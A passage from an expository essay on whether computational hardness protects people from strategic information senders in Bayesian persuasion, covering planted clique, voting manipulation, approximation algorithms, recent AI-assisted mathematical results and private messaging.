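Hardness proofs produce specific hard instances, which tend to look artificial. In *Hardness Self-Amplification*, a set of slides on average-case complexity, Shimizu attributes this to gadgets, the extra parts a reduction adds to encode one problem as another. Gadgets give these instances a special structure, so the proofs don't show whether unstructured instances are also hard.

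In the election built from three clubs, the fans are a gadget. The candidate needs 8 of 15 votes, and one of the sender's two announcements produces 8 votes while the other produces 7. If 7 votes were enough, the candidate would win after either announcement. If the candidate needed 9, no announcement would win, because that would take two people who belong to all three clubs. The answer depends on whether two clubs share two members only when the candidate needs exactly 8 votes. Longer lists of clubs make the question hard at many thresholds, but the theorist still has to tune the payoffs and the number of votes needed so that a candidate who is one club short loses. Real electorates might contain something similar, but the proof gives no reason to expect it.

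Other NP-hard problems have turned out to be much easier in practice than in the worst case. One is SAT, the general version of 3-SAT, which doesn't limit how many variables a condition may involve. In *Some Improved SAT Algorithms*, lecture notes for an MIT course, Vassilevska Williams and Williams (2024) write that programs often solve practical SAT problems very efficiently, although some practical instances still take exponential time. Difficulty also varies among random 3-SAT formulas, and the hardest have about 4.3 conditions per variable. With far fewer conditions, programs quickly find values that satisfy them all, and with far more, they reach a contradiction sooner.

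The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour through a list of places, is NP-hard too. In 2006 David Applegate, Robert Bixby, Vašek Chvátal, William Cook and colleagues found a tour through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that no shorter one exists. An algorithm that needed 2^n steps for n points could not have solved the problem for even a hundred points.

These successes show that NP-hardness is poor evidence that the instances people want to solve are hard. A sender could try the same kind of software on a persuasion problem, but it might not work, since an advertising platform's problems may have nothing in common with chip layouts.

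### Why cryptography can rely on hardness

Cryptographers also rely on intractability for protection, and their case is much stronger because the defender creates the hard problem. In RSA, someone who wants to receive secret messages picks two large primes at random and publishes their product. An eavesdropper who could factor the product could read the messages. Worst-case hardness would be useless here because it guarantees only that some keys are safe, and a user needs to know that the key just generated is safe. The system needs average-case hardness, which means that nearly every key it generates must resist attack.

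The defender also chooses the size of the problem. With an ordinary secret key of n bits, an attacker who tries every key needs up to 2^n attempts. Each extra bit doubles the attacker's work but adds almost nothing to the defender's, so the defender can respond to faster computers by switching to a longer key.

Cryptographers learned early that basing encryption on an NP-hard problem does not guarantee security. In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published an encryption system based on subset sum, the NP-hard problem of deciding whether some of the numbers on a list add up to a given total. The intended recipient needed a fast way to decrypt messages, so the system used only lists with a hidden structure. In 1982 Adi Shamir found a fast way to exploit that structure and broke the basic version of the system, even though subset sum remains NP-hard.

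In persuasion, nobody plays the defender. The states of the world come from products, job applicants or road conditions, and the payoffs come from what people want. Receivers don't choose their tastes to defeat the sender, and they can't make the problem larger when computers improve. The sender has the most control over the instance and can shrink it by grouping states into broad categories or addressing a smaller audience.

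Cryptographic assumptions also survive years of deliberate attack before people rely on them, but they may still fail. *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, calls the assumptions behind public-key encryption shaky and warns that AI might break them. The instances that real senders face have had no comparable test.

### Planted clique

Some of the theorems about zero-sum games come closer to the cryptographic standard, because they start from a problem that researchers believe is hard on average. Suppose there are a million people, and a coin toss decides for each pair whether the two know each other. The largest clique, or group whose members all know one another, that arises by chance has about 33 members. Then 100 people are picked at random and all introduced to each other. The task is to find this planted clique from the list of who knows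 whom.

Counting acquaintances does not reveal the planted clique. A typical person knows about 500,000 others, give or take 500. Each clique member gains only about 50 acquaintances, because the coin tosses had already produced about half of the 99 links, and a gain of 50 is too small to distinguish from random variation. If the clique had 10,000 members, each would gain about 5,000 acquaintances and stand out. More refined methods can find cliques as small as roughly √n members in a network of n people, or about 1,000 members here.

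*Planted Clique Conjectures Are Equivalent* (Hirahara and Shimizu, 2024) states the planted clique conjecture as the claim that no polynomial-time algorithm finds a planted clique much smaller than √n. A slower method can find one. For any 20 members of the clique, the people who know all 20 are the other 80 members plus, on average, about one outsider, since a million divided by 2^20 is roughly one. A computer could therefore find the clique by trying every set of 20 people, but there are about 4 × 10^101 such sets. For n people, the sets need about log₂ n members, so the method takes quasi-polynomial time. Cleverer searches start from smaller sets and need far fewer trials. They are consistent with the conjecture, which concerns how the work grows with the network, not how much work a network of a million people requires.

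The conjecture is about typical networks, which NP-hardness does not address. Hirahara and Shimizu strengthened it by proving that many versions of it are equivalent. If a fast algorithm found the clique in even a small share of random networks, and that share did not shrink too quickly as the networks grew, their reductions would turn it into an algorithm that fails with exponentially small probability. Therefore, either some fast algorithm almost always succeeds or every fast algorithm almost always fails, so a one-in-ten success rate cannot be the best a sender can achieve. One of the equivalent versions is a worst-case statement about finding cliques in networks that have no short description.

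Researchers have also proved, without assuming any conjecture, that particular methods cannot succeed. In *Average-Case Hardness of Binary-Encoded Clique in Proof and Communication Complexity*, De Rezende, Engström and colleagues studied the related task of proving that a random network has no large clique. They showed that such proofs are exponentially long if they use only cutting planes, a style of reasoning from integer programming, and the problem is written in a certain binary form. Cryptographers have built secret-sharing schemes on a similar assumption, that nobody can efficiently tell whether a given random pattern of links is part of a larger random network. In *Low-degree Security of the Planted Random Subgraph Problem*, Bogdanov, Jones and colleagues (2024) proved that tests based on low-degree polynomials, which include many standard statistical methods, fail at this task.

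The hardness results of Dughmi and of Bhaskar and colleagues therefore apply to more than a few rare cases of persuasion. An algorithm that found good enough announcements for even a modest share of the games in their proofs would contradict the conjecture. The NP-hardness proofs for crowds and electorates don't show this, because they would hold even if hard instances were extremely rare.

But "typical" here means typical of games that the theorists constructed. The network is random, but the rest of the game is fixed, including the opponent's extra moves in the game of Bhaskar and colleagues. Nobody has reason to think that a platform's problems resemble random draws from that distribution. The assumption is also riskier than P ≠ NP, because the planted clique conjecture implies P ≠ NP but could be false even if P ≠ NP is true.

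### The precedent of voting manipulation

Voting theorists have tried before to use worst-case hardness as protection against strategic behaviour. A voter whose favourite has no chance may do better by voting for a second choice. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that under every voting rule that lets any of three or more candidates win, apart from dictatorship, some voter can sometimes gain by voting insincerely.

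Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989), in *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, proposed that computational complexity could protect elections from manipulation. An insincere ballot that would help a voter matters less if the voter cannot work out which ballot it is. They found that many common rules lack this protection. A voter who knows the other ballots can put the preferred candidate first and then fill the remaining places one at a time, each with someone who would not overtake that candidate from there. This procedure either produces a successful ballot or shows that none exists. But they also found that a version of Copeland's method resists manipulation. Copeland's method scores candidates by their wins in head-to-head contests, and this version breaks ties by adding up the scores of the opponents each candidate beat. Counting the votes under this rule is easy,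 but finding a successful manipulation is NP-hard, even for a voter who knows every other ballot.

Conitzer and Sandholm (2006) later studied how often manipulation is hard in *Nonexistence of Voting Rules That Are Usually Hard to Manipulate*. They considered elections in which a group of manipulators can make either of exactly two candidates win, and in which ranking one of them first and the other last never backfires. Manipulating these elections is simple. The group tries an arbitrary set of ballots and notes the winner. It then goes through the other candidates, ranking each first and the original winner last, until the result changes. With ten candidates, this takes at most ten trials. No rule can be hard to manipulate in most cases if a large share of its manipulable elections have these two properties, and in experiments Conitzer and Sandholm found that common rules clearly meet this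 condition.

Friedgut, Kalai and Nisan (2008), in *Elections Can Be Manipulated Often*, removed the need for any calculation. They assumed three candidates, random preferences and a rule that treats the candidates alike and is not close to a dictatorship. A randomly chosen voter who submits a random ballot then gains with a probability that shrinks only polynomially as the electorate grows. Walsh (2010) tested the single transferable vote, another rule that is NP-hard to manipulate, on both random and real elections. In almost all of them a computer could easily find a successful ballot for a single voter or prove that none existed. By the time Faliszewski and Procaccia (2010) surveyed two decades of this research, they could give it the title *AI's War on Manipulation: Are We Winning?*

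The precedent from elections weakens premise 2, because some of the problems proved NP-hard there turned out to protect almost nobody. This was so even though election designers could choose a rule for its resistance to manipulation, which receivers cannot do. Still, for several reasons, the comparison does not show that persuasion is usually easy.

Elections tend to have few candidates. Five candidates allow only 120 possible rankings, so a single manipulator can try them all. Xu showed that public persuasion is also tractable when the number of states is fixed, but a platform that deals with many products may face a huge number of states.

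Conitzer and Sandholm's method also works because raising a candidate on the ballot generally helps that candidate. Public messages lack this regularity, because news that persuades one receiver can dissuade another. A sender also has to find a whole scheme whose posteriors average to the prior, rather than the single effective ballot a manipulator needs.

"Often" can also refer to a success probability that shrinks polynomially as the electorate grows, which could be one in a million for a million voters. That is enough to refute a claim of average-case hardness as theorists define it, but such rare success would matter little to a voter.

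### How far computing power reaches

If a sender does face a large hard instance, computing power helps little. A machine performing 10^18 operations a second would take about three years to perform 10^26 operations. The table shows the longest input that this budget can handle at various running times, with all constants set to one. It also shows the results for 10^16 operations, which a fast laptop could perform in about a day, and for 10^29 operations, a thousand times the main budget.

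| Running time | 10^16 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^29 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| n³ | 215,000 | 460 million | 4.6 billion |
| n^10 | 40 | 400 | 790 |
| n^(log₂ n) | 160 | 630 | 900 |
| 2^√n | 2,800 | 7,500 | 9,300 |
| 2^n | 53 | 86 | 96 |

If a problem of size n takes 2^n operations, a sender that can perform ten billion times as many operations as the laptop raises the largest solvable size from 53 to 86, and a further thousandfold increase raises it to 96. For quasi-polynomial problems, these two larger senders can reach sizes of about 630 and 900. But a quasi-polynomial problem with a million parts would take around 10^120 operations, far more than any sender could perform. Hardness therefore limits even very large senders on large hard instances, and this part of premise 2 holds up well.

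A platform must also divide its computation among the problems it solves. If it spends 10^26 operations on a billion different persuasion problems, each gets 10^17. The largest problem it can solve then falls to 56 parts if a problem with n parts takes 2^n operations, and to about 180 if it takes n^(log₂ n). A scheme that can be reused for many people is worth more computation than one that serves a single decision.

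Neither the table nor a proof of NP-hardness shows which row a given problem belongs in. Even if P ≠ NP, an NP-hard problem might take 2^√n steps, which would allow inputs of 7,500 parts on the main budget. If it took 1.1^n steps, which is still exponential, the limit would be about 630 instead of 86. Details that theorists normally ignore can matter more than the hardware. Doubling the exponent from log₂ n to 2 log₂ n cuts the quasi-polynomial limit on the main budget from 630 to 95, a bigger change than the one from a thousandfold increase in computing power.

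The usual ranking of running times can also be wrong at these sizes. The n^10 algorithm is polynomial, but on every budget in the table, the longest input it can handle is shorter than the longest the quasi-polynomial algorithm can handle. Similarly, 2^√n eventually exceeds n^(log₂ n), but it is smaller for input sizes between 16 and 65,536.

A sender with a lot of money might therefore gain more from better algorithms than from more machines. The tour of 85,900 points is an extreme example, because brute force at 2^n would allow only 86 points, and no realistic computer could have made up the difference.

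### Whether the conjectures are true

All of the hardness results depend on conjectures, which can turn out to be false, as the exponential time hypothesis did in October. In addition to OpenAI's refutation, Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also refutes the hypothesis. Its title means that the exponent grows more slowly than n. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16 without human input. The algorithm also solves the harder problem of counting how many assignments satisfy a formula, and the result has a formal proof in the proof checker Lean.

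OpenAI's algorithm is even less practical than its running time suggests. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used the parameters in the company's paper to calculate that the version with the best bound is just an exhaustive search on inputs with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store a larger input, so a sender gains nothing from the algorithm itself.

Other results from the same months support hardness. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reports that OpenAI proved Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that many optimisation problems are NP-hard to approximate even slightly better than a standard method does. Theorems that relied on it now depend only on P ≠ NP.

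The November proofs about circuits for the permanent support the same conclusion, but they also show how little a lower bound may imply about problems of realistic size. According to Aaronson, Anthropic's version proves that a circuit computing the permanent of an n-by-n table needs at least about exp((log n)^(4/3)) operations, ignoring a constant. For a thousand rows, using base 2 and setting constants to one, that is about three million operations, which a laptop performs in well under a second. The best known circuits need about 2^n operations, so the true minimum is probably far higher, but the theorem does not guarantee it. A proof of P ≠ NP might be just as weak at ordinary sizes.

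P versus NP was still open in early December 2026. The planted clique conjecture was therefore also unproved, since a proof of it would settle P ≠ NP. Aaronson, a complexity theorist, had been 97 percent confident that P ≠ NP, dropped to 95 percent after the exponential time hypothesis was refuted, and rose to 96 percent after the result on the permanent. A day later, Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, expected a proof of P ≠ NP before long. A post on the blog Computational Complexity expressed more doubt.

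There are also rumours of unpublished results. In late November, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) described speculation that AI companies were withholding discoveries too dangerous to release, but noted that no AI had publicly shown that it could break widely used modern encryption. In *Every call*, Aaronson (2026) reported having specific information that the companies would soon release a major advance in theoretical code-breaking that posed no imminent danger to systems in use. Aaronson had heard only rumours of anything more serious, but thought they deserved attention because earlier ones had come true.

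According to headlines on the news page *Math* at AIAIAI.FYI, Anthropic had announced by early December that unreleased Claude models found theoretical flaws in post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption meant to resist quantum computers. This may be the advance that Aaronson had in mind. The page also lists, as a rumour, a Washington Post report that technology firms sped up their encryption upgrades after the US National Security Agency warned of an unpublished AI discovery.

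Even if the rumours are true, they concern cryptography, not persuasion. Few theorists believe that factoring or the other problems behind common encryption systems are NP-hard. A fast way to break those systems would therefore not settle P versus NP or invalidate the theorems about crowds and electorates.

A proof that P = NP, by contrast, would remove the assumption behind those theorems, but it would not necessarily give senders a usable method. Nicky Mouha, a cryptographer whom Basu and Sabin interviewed, made the same point about encryption, which would become breakable in theory but not necessarily in practice. For example, an algorithm that takes n^100 steps runs in polynomial time, but it would exceed a budget of 10^26 operations even on an input of length two.

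## Schemes that are nearly optimal and nearly persuasive

Premise 3 of the protection argument is that a sender without the best scheme gets much less. This is mostly false for a single receiver who picks from a short list, because the sender can come as close to the optimum as it likes if the receiver overlooks small losses. With a crowd or an electorate, whether the premise holds depends much more on what the receivers overlook.

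### Sampling the states

Dughmi and Xu give an algorithm for one receiver that works for any prior, including one where the options differ and their payoffs are correlated. The sender doesn't need a description of the prior. It only needs a way to draw random states from it, such as a simulator or a large file of past cases. Payoffs lie between −1 and 1. Once the sender knows the true state, it takes four steps:

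1. Draw K − 1 more states at random from the prior.
2. Insert the true state at a random place in the list.
3. Solve the sender's linear program as if the K states on the list were equally likely and no others existed, letting the receiver lose up to epsilon by obeying a recommendation.
4. Find what the solution recommends in the true state, and send that.

Suppose the prosecutor doesn't know that a third of defendants are guilty, but can add nine randomly chosen old cases, whose verdicts are now known to be right or wrong, to the present one. If four of the ten defendants are guilty, the best scheme for these ten cases reports "guilty" for those four and for four of the six innocent, so an innocent defendant in the present case gets a "guilty" report with probability 2/3. If only two are guilty, that probability is 1/4. Averaged over all the old cases the prosecutor might draw, the judge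 convicts 65 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent under the best scheme for a prosecutor who knows that a third of defendants are guilty. Epsilon can be zero in this example.

Shuffling the list makes the scheme nearly persuasive. Someone who saw the list but not the position of the true state would consider all K entries equally likely, and the linear program ensures that such a person loses at most epsilon by obeying. The real receiver doesn't see the list, but because this bound holds for every possible list, it also holds on average. It holds for any K, though a short list lowers the sender's payoff.

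The sender needs a long list because the best scheme may make some recommendations very rarely, and a short list may not contain the states that justify them. In their proof, Dughmi and Xu take the best scheme and replace every recommendation that it makes with probability below ε/(4n), where n is the number of actions, with an honest one that names the receiver's best action in the true state. This costs the sender at most ε/2. Honest recommendations are persuasive on any list, and a long list represents the frequent ones well enough. The following length is sufficient:

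```
K = (256 n² / ε⁴) · ln(4n / ε)
```

With an epsilon of 0.1, K is about 1.5 billion for ten actions and about 49 billion for fifty. Fifty stocks with three possible types each have far more possible states than that, but a linear program with 49 billion states is still enormous, and the algorithm solves a new one for every message. The formula is a worst-case bound, though, and ten files were enough in the prosecutor example.

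The algorithm still applies when computing the exact optimal value is #P-hard, so this hardness lowers the sender's payoff by at most epsilon. It does not cover a client who buys a portfolio, because each portfolio counts as a separate action and the number of portfolios is exponential.

*Bayesian Persuasion for Algorithmic Recourse* (Harris, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2021) studies a similar problem, in which a lender keeps its credit-scoring rule secret but advises applicants on how to improve their scores. The lender wants them to pay off debt rather than rearrange their accounts to look safer. The scoring rule is the state. The exact linear program can have exponentially many unknowns even in simple cases, so Harris and colleagues provide a polynomial-time approximation scheme. In simulations based partly on real home-equity credit data, the best advice policy served the lender much better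 than revealing the whole rule or none of it.

### What sampling cannot do

No sampling algorithm can guarantee both exact persuasiveness and a payoff close to the optimum. Dughmi and Xu show this with a town that wants a commuter to walk to work. On a sunny day, walking is worth 1 to the commuter and driving 0. On a rainy day, driving is worth 1 and walking 1 − δ, where δ is small. If it always rains, the town cannot persuade the commuter to walk. But if the chance of sun is 2δ/(1 + 2δ), the town can persuade the commuter to walk every day by always recommending it, because the large gain on a rare sunny day outweighs the small losses in the rain.

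If δ is 0.001, the sun shines on about one day in 500, and a sample of 100 days from this climate contains no sunny days 82 percent of the time. When that happens, the town can't tell whether to recommend walking always or never. It needs on the order of 1/δ samples to find out, and δ can be arbitrarily small. If the commuter overlooks a loss of 0.001, the town can recommend walking in either climate.

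Dughmi and Xu prove a similar result for a sender who insists on the exact optimum but lets the receiver lose a little. Both results concern what the sender knows, not how fast it computes. A town with a reliable climate forecast can solve its linear program exactly, since the program has only two states and two actions.

### Judging each option separately

When the options are independent and identically distributed and never give the sender a negative payoff, the sender can do well without any tolerance from the receiver. The best scheme is also computable in this case, but Dughmi and Xu describe a much simpler one, in which the sender decides separately whether to flag each of the n options. The probability of a flag depends only on the option's type and is set so that each option has a 1/n chance overall. The receiver then picks a flagged option if there is one.

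The flagging probabilities come from a small linear program that drops the requirement to recommend exactly one option in each state, so the program's value is at least the true optimum. The sender earns that value on average when at least one option is flagged, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − 1/n)^n. This probability is always more than 1 − 1/e, which gives the scheme its 63 percent guarantee.

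In the example with two stocks, the adviser flags every moderate stock and a quarter of the others, so each stock has a 1/2 chance of being flagged. A flagged stock is moderate two-thirds of the time. Its short-term return averages slightly more than 1, compared with exactly 1 for an unflagged stock, so the investor prefers a flagged one. At least one stock is flagged three-quarters of the time, which gives the adviser an expected long-term return of 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2. The best scheme gives 5/9, so the simple one achieves 90 percent of the optimum.

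### Coarse beliefs for a crowd

A sender with a public message must search infinitely many beliefs for ones that lead many people to act. An approximation scheme restricts the search to coarse beliefs, in which the probability of each state is a multiple of 1/K. With three states and K = 2, there are six coarse beliefs, of which three put all the probability on one state and three split it evenly between two. For each coarse belief, the sender works out which people would act if they tolerated a loss of epsilon. The sender then uses a linear program to choose how often to induce each belief, so that the beliefs average to the prior.

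Coarse beliefs are enough because random samples can approximate any belief that the best scheme induces. If the sender draws K states at random from such a belief, their frequencies form a coarse belief. Over many draws, these frequencies average to the original belief, so the sender can replace it with this random mixture. For large K, a receiver's expected payoff under the frequencies is rarely more than epsilon away from the payoff under the original belief. A receiver who would have acted under the original belief therefore still acts after nearly every draw, if they tolerate a loss of epsilon.

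A few receivers may still drop out, and the damage depends on what the sender wants. Xu studies submodular payoffs, where an extra receiver adds no more when many others already act than when few do. The share of receivers who act is one example. If more receivers never hurt the sender and each drops out with probability at most epsilon, Xu proves that the expected payoff falls by at most the fraction epsilon, even if the dropouts are correlated. This bound can fail in elections. If a candidate needs all 100 votes and one voter, chosen at random, always drops out, the candidate always loses even though each voter has a 99 percent chance of voting as planned.

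Castiglioni and colleagues handle payoffs of this kind by making K large enough that probably nobody drops out. K must then grow with the logarithm of the problem's size n, so the number of coarse beliefs becomes quasi-polynomial, roughly n^(log(n/δ)/ε²), where δ is the share of the payoff that the sender gives up. With n at 1,000 and both ε and δ at 0.1, this is about 10^2,763. Premise 3 therefore still holds for elections in the worst case, provided that the new assumption on which the matching lower bound depends is true.

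Xu's scheme for submodular payoffs runs in polynomial time for each fixed ε, but this doesn't make it practical. Xu's theorem states the running time with an exponent of 1/ε, but the number of beliefs that the algorithm lists can grow like the number of states to the power K, where K = 2 ln(2/ε)/ε². When ε is 0.1, K is about 599.

With few states, the sender may do better with Xu's exact method. Each receiver has a flat boundary between the beliefs that lead them to act and those that don't. These boundaries divide the space of beliefs into regions, and the same receivers act throughout a region. Apart from some degenerate cases, the sender needs at most one message per region. The table compares the number of coarse beliefs with the largest possible number of regions.

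| States | Coarse beliefs, epsilon 0.1 | Regions, 100 receivers | Regions, 1 million receivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 180,000 | 5,000 | 5 × 10^11 |
| 5 | 5 × 10^9 | 4 million | 4 × 10^22 |
| 10 | 3 × 10^19 | 2 × 10^12 | 3 × 10^48 |

For a hundred receivers, the exact method has far fewer cases to consider than the approximate one, and it requires no tolerance. For a million receivers, the approximate method has fewer cases because it considers only coarse beliefs. Neither method is feasible for ten states and many receivers, at least as written.

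A sender might get good results with a much smaller K than the formula requires. With K = 20, there are 10,626 coarse beliefs for five states and about 10 million for ten. The sender could also count only those receivers who would act without any tolerance, which makes the scheme exactly persuasive. The sender would have no guarantee that the scheme is close to optimal, but could calculate its expected payoff and use the scheme if that is high enough.

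### What receivers overlook

The tolerance a given epsilon requires depends on the stakes. On a scale where −1 means losing $10,000 and 1 means gaining $10,000, an epsilon of 0.1 is $1,000. Someone choosing a film may not notice a twentieth of the difference between the best and worst outcomes, but someone choosing a mortgage probably will.

Definitions of epsilon also differ. Dughmi and Xu limit what the receiver can lose by obeying any one message. Xu's formal definition limits that loss multiplied by the message's probability. A receiver can lose at most 1 on Xu's scale, so if epsilon is 0.1, a message sent less than a tenth of the time meets this definition however bad its advice is. Xu's algorithm also meets Dughmi and Xu's stricter limit, because no receiver can lose more than epsilon by obeying any one of its messages.

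A receiver who ignores small differences may also choose an action that is worse for the sender. *Computational Aspects of Bayesian Persuasion under Approximate Best Response* (Yang and Zhang, 2024) studies a receiver who may take any action close enough to the best one, and a sender who has to plan for whichever of those actions is worst for the sender. In the paper's example, a third of a seller's apples are good, and the seller describes every good apple and 49.9 percent of the bad ones as "probably good". A buyer who thinks that 32 percent of the apples are good, instead of 33.3 percent, never buys.

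The courtroom shows how much the two kinds of receiver differ, even when both ignore differences of up to 0.1:

| Judge | Chance of guilt needed to convict | Conviction rate under the best scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys unless disobeying would gain more than 0.1 | 45 percent | 74 percent |
| Always takes the best action | 50 percent | 67 percent |
| May acquit unless convicting is better by at least 0.1 | 55 percent | 61 percent |

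The unpredictable judge also makes the computation harder. Yang and Zhang show that a sender who only recommends actions, which is enough in the standard model, can now lose half the optimal value. In their example, the sender and receiver both want the action to match the state, which is 0 or 1 with almost equal probability. Very rarely, a third state occurs in which the action doesn't matter to either of them. The receiver is so careless that it is guaranteed to choose the right action only when it is certain of the state. The sender therefore needs a third message for the third state. With only two messages, it has to use one of them for the third state as well, and the receiver may choose wrongly after that message.

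In general, a message must now determine both the receiver's best action and the whole set of actions the receiver might take. For n actions there are up to n·2^(n−1) such messages, or about 16 billion for thirty actions. Yang and Zhang give exact polynomial-time algorithms for cases with few actions or few states, and prove that no such algorithm works in general unless P = NP. Their quasi-polynomial algorithm for the general problem comes within any fixed additive error of the optimum. Unpredictability thus gives receivers some protection, although in the courtroom example the prosecutor loses only six percentage points.

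### Restoring full persuasiveness

If the receiver won't accept even a small loss, the sender can sometimes repair an epsilon-persuasive scheme by ignoring it with probability w and instead recommending whatever is best for the receiver in the true state. The receiver can't tell these recommendations from the scheme's, so including them makes every recommendation more credible.

Suppose that each action the scheme recommends is the receiver's best by a margin of at least D in states with total probability at least p. Honest recommendations of an action then give the receiver an expected gain of at least w·p·D over any alternative, while the original scheme's recommendations of it cost at most (1 − w)·ε. The gain covers the cost if

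```
w ≥ ε / (ε + pD)
```

This is sufficient, but often more than the sender needs. Under the scheme for the tolerant judge, the prosecutor wins 74 percent of cases. A third of defendants are guilty, and the judge gains 1 by convicting rather than acquitting each of them, so the formula gives a w of 23 percent. A more exact calculation shows that 18 percent is enough, which lowers the conviction rate to 67 percent, the optimum for a judge with no tolerance.

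The sender loses little from the repair only if epsilon is much smaller than pD. When it always rains, walking is never the commuter's best action, so p is zero and the repair fails however often the sender is honest. A smaller epsilon also requires a much larger sample. For ten actions, reducing epsilon from 0.1 to 0.001 multiplies the K in Dughmi and Xu's formula by more than 100 million.

Public messages are harder to repair, because honesty has to make the same message more credible to everyone who acts on it, and there may be no state in which all of them want to act. Suppose the graph in Xu and Dughmi's hardness proof has 1,000 receivers with 50 neighbours each. Without any information, acting lowers each receiver's payoff by about 0.05 on average, because the state is a neighbouring vertex one time in twenty. Receivers who tolerate an average loss of 0.1 will therefore all act on a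 message that carries no information, but if they tolerate no loss, two neighbours never act together.

A small amount of honesty cannot always repair such schemes efficiently unless P = NP, because a sender could combine a repair that always worked with Xu's algorithm and come close to the best exactly persuasive scheme in polynomial time. Xu also proves that constant-factor approximation is still NP-hard when n receivers tolerate a loss of 1/(4n), which is 0.00025 for a thousand people. For public messages, premise 3 is therefore much stronger if receivers tolerate little or no loss than if they tolerate more.

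### Persuasion by parts

A sender may also use a simpler scheme because no single source sees the whole state. In *Persuasion by Parts*, Jia, Wang and Xu (2026) consider a company division that wants its board to approve a nationwide launch. Each regional branch studies its own market and reports without seeing the other branches' results. The division chooses the reporting rules in advance, and the board approves if the expected total profit is high enough.

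In their smallest example, two independent sources each have a value of 1 or −2 with equal probability, and the receiver acts if the expected total is at least zero. A sender who sees both values can send the same message in every case except when both are −2. The totals in those three cases are 2, −1 and −1, which average to zero, so the receiver acts with probability 3/4. With separate sources, the highest achievable probability is 3/5. One source reveals nothing, so its expected value stays at −1/2. The other gives a favourable report whenever its value is 1 and a fifth of the time when it is −2. Its expected value after a favourable report is 1/2, which is just enough to offset the silent source.

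Jia and colleagues prove that if a sender who sees everything can get the receiver to act with probability q, separate sources can do so with probability at least q²/36. This holds for any number of sources if their values are independent and the receiver cares about their sum. When every source gives its most favourable report as often as it can, the guarantee for n sources is only q^n. With twenty sources and q = 1/2, that is about one in a million, compared with one in 144 under the new guarantee.

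The scheme makes it unlikely that several sources are vague at once. Most sources reveal their values, and the probabilities of giving a vague favourable report add up to q/6. When one source gives such a report, the other values are high enough with probability at least q/3, and another source is also vague with probability at most q/6. The receiver therefore acts with probability at least (q/6)(q/3 − q/6) = q²/36. If the sources cannot give vague favourable reports often enough, full disclosure does at least as well.

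The sender can construct nearly as good a scheme in polynomial time, although computing the exact probability that the sum is high enough is #P-hard. If the sender doesn't know the receiver's standard, it can use a scheme based only on the prior that guarantees a probability of almost the order of q² whatever the standard is.

The guarantee is weak, however, and the square is unavoidable. Suppose the receiver acts only if the expected total is at least 1. One source is worth 0.99 a tenth of the time, and the other is worth 11 once in 10,000 times. Both are otherwise worth nothing. A sender who sees both can put the rare 11 into the same message as the frequent 0.99, which raises the average to 1, and the receiver acts 10 percent of the time. Separate sources achieve at most about 1.2 percent, because the second source's message can't depend on whether the first is worth 0.99. If the sources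 are correlated, they may achieve almost nothing even when a fully informed sender succeeds half the time. Premise 3 can therefore hold for a sender who has to handle each source separately, but more computing power would not help, because the cause is that the information is divided.

AI systems did much of the mathematical work. Jia and colleagues began in May 2026 and could not settle their first conjecture, either on their own or in a long exploration with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Pro. They developed the proofs mainly with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and to a lesser extent with Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5. The early proofs were long and gave weaker bounds. Later attempts produced the quadratic bound with a much simpler argument. The researchers chose and directed the questions, selected and reorganised the proof ideas, replaced some steps and checked the result. They doubt that the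 proof ideas they gave the systems early on made much difference.

This is one team's account, and the team notes that it had no control group. But it suggests that a sender with access to such systems could search for good approximations to its own problem instead of waiting for theorists to publish them. Where nobody has found a good scheme or proved that finding one is hard, receivers should not count on the problem staying open.

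## Personalised messages and other tractable cases

In some settings, the problem's structure makes the best scheme easy to compute exactly, so the sender doesn't need an approximation, and premises 1 and 3 of the protection argument both fail. The most important of these settings for online platforms is private messaging, since platforms can show each user something different.

### Why private messages are easier

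The graph problem used to prove that public persuasion is hard becomes easy once the messages are private. In that problem, two neighbours never act on the same public message. Private messages remove this conflict because neither neighbour knows what the other was told. A sender that wants as many people as possible to act can therefore solve the problem separately for each receiver. It recommends acting in the state where that receiver gains, then adds the states where the receiver loses, smallest losses first, until the expected losses offset the expected gain.

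In the square of four receivers, each receiver always acts when the state is their own vertex, gaining 1/2, or the opposite vertex, losing 1/16. The net gain of 7/16 lets the sender also recommend acting some of the time in the two neighbouring states, where the receiver loses 1 by acting. Each receiver then acts 61 percent of the time, so on average 2.4 of the four act, compared with two under the best public scheme. For 1,000 receivers with 50 neighbours each, the same calculation gives 95 percent. No public message can persuade more than half of them, because an independent set in such a network never contains more than half the vertices. A sender who can message receivers privately therefore does better here with simple arithmetic than a sender with unlimited computing power and only a public channel.

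Xu and Dughmi write the two problems as linear programs that differ only in the conditions for obedience. With private messages, a receiver's willingness to obey depends only on how often the sender tells that receiver to act in each state. With a public message, it depends on the whole list of receivers told to act, so the program needs a separate condition for every receiver on every possible list. With 300 receivers, there are about 3 × 10^92 conditions instead of 300.

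Private messages also let the sender control which receivers act together. In an example from Xu and Dughmi, a sender needs at least one of n identical receivers to act. A receiver who acts gains 1 in the good state and loses 1 in the bad state, and the good state has probability 1/(n + 1). With nine receivers, the state is good one time in ten. Identical receivers all respond to a public message in the same way, and the sender can get them to act at most 20 percent of the time. With private messages, the academic adviser's method for two fellowship programmes works for any number of receivers. The sender tells everyone to act in the good state and one randomly chosen receiver to act in the bad state, so somebody always acts. In general, the sender can succeed with probability 1 using private messages and 2/(n + 1) using public messages. With 999 receivers, the probability using public messages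 is 0.2 percent.

The size of this advantage depends on the sender's goal. If the sender wanted to maximise the expected number of receivers who act, private messages would give no advantage in this example, because each of the identical receivers acts at most 20 percent of the time whether messages are public or private.

### Prices for the receivers' trust

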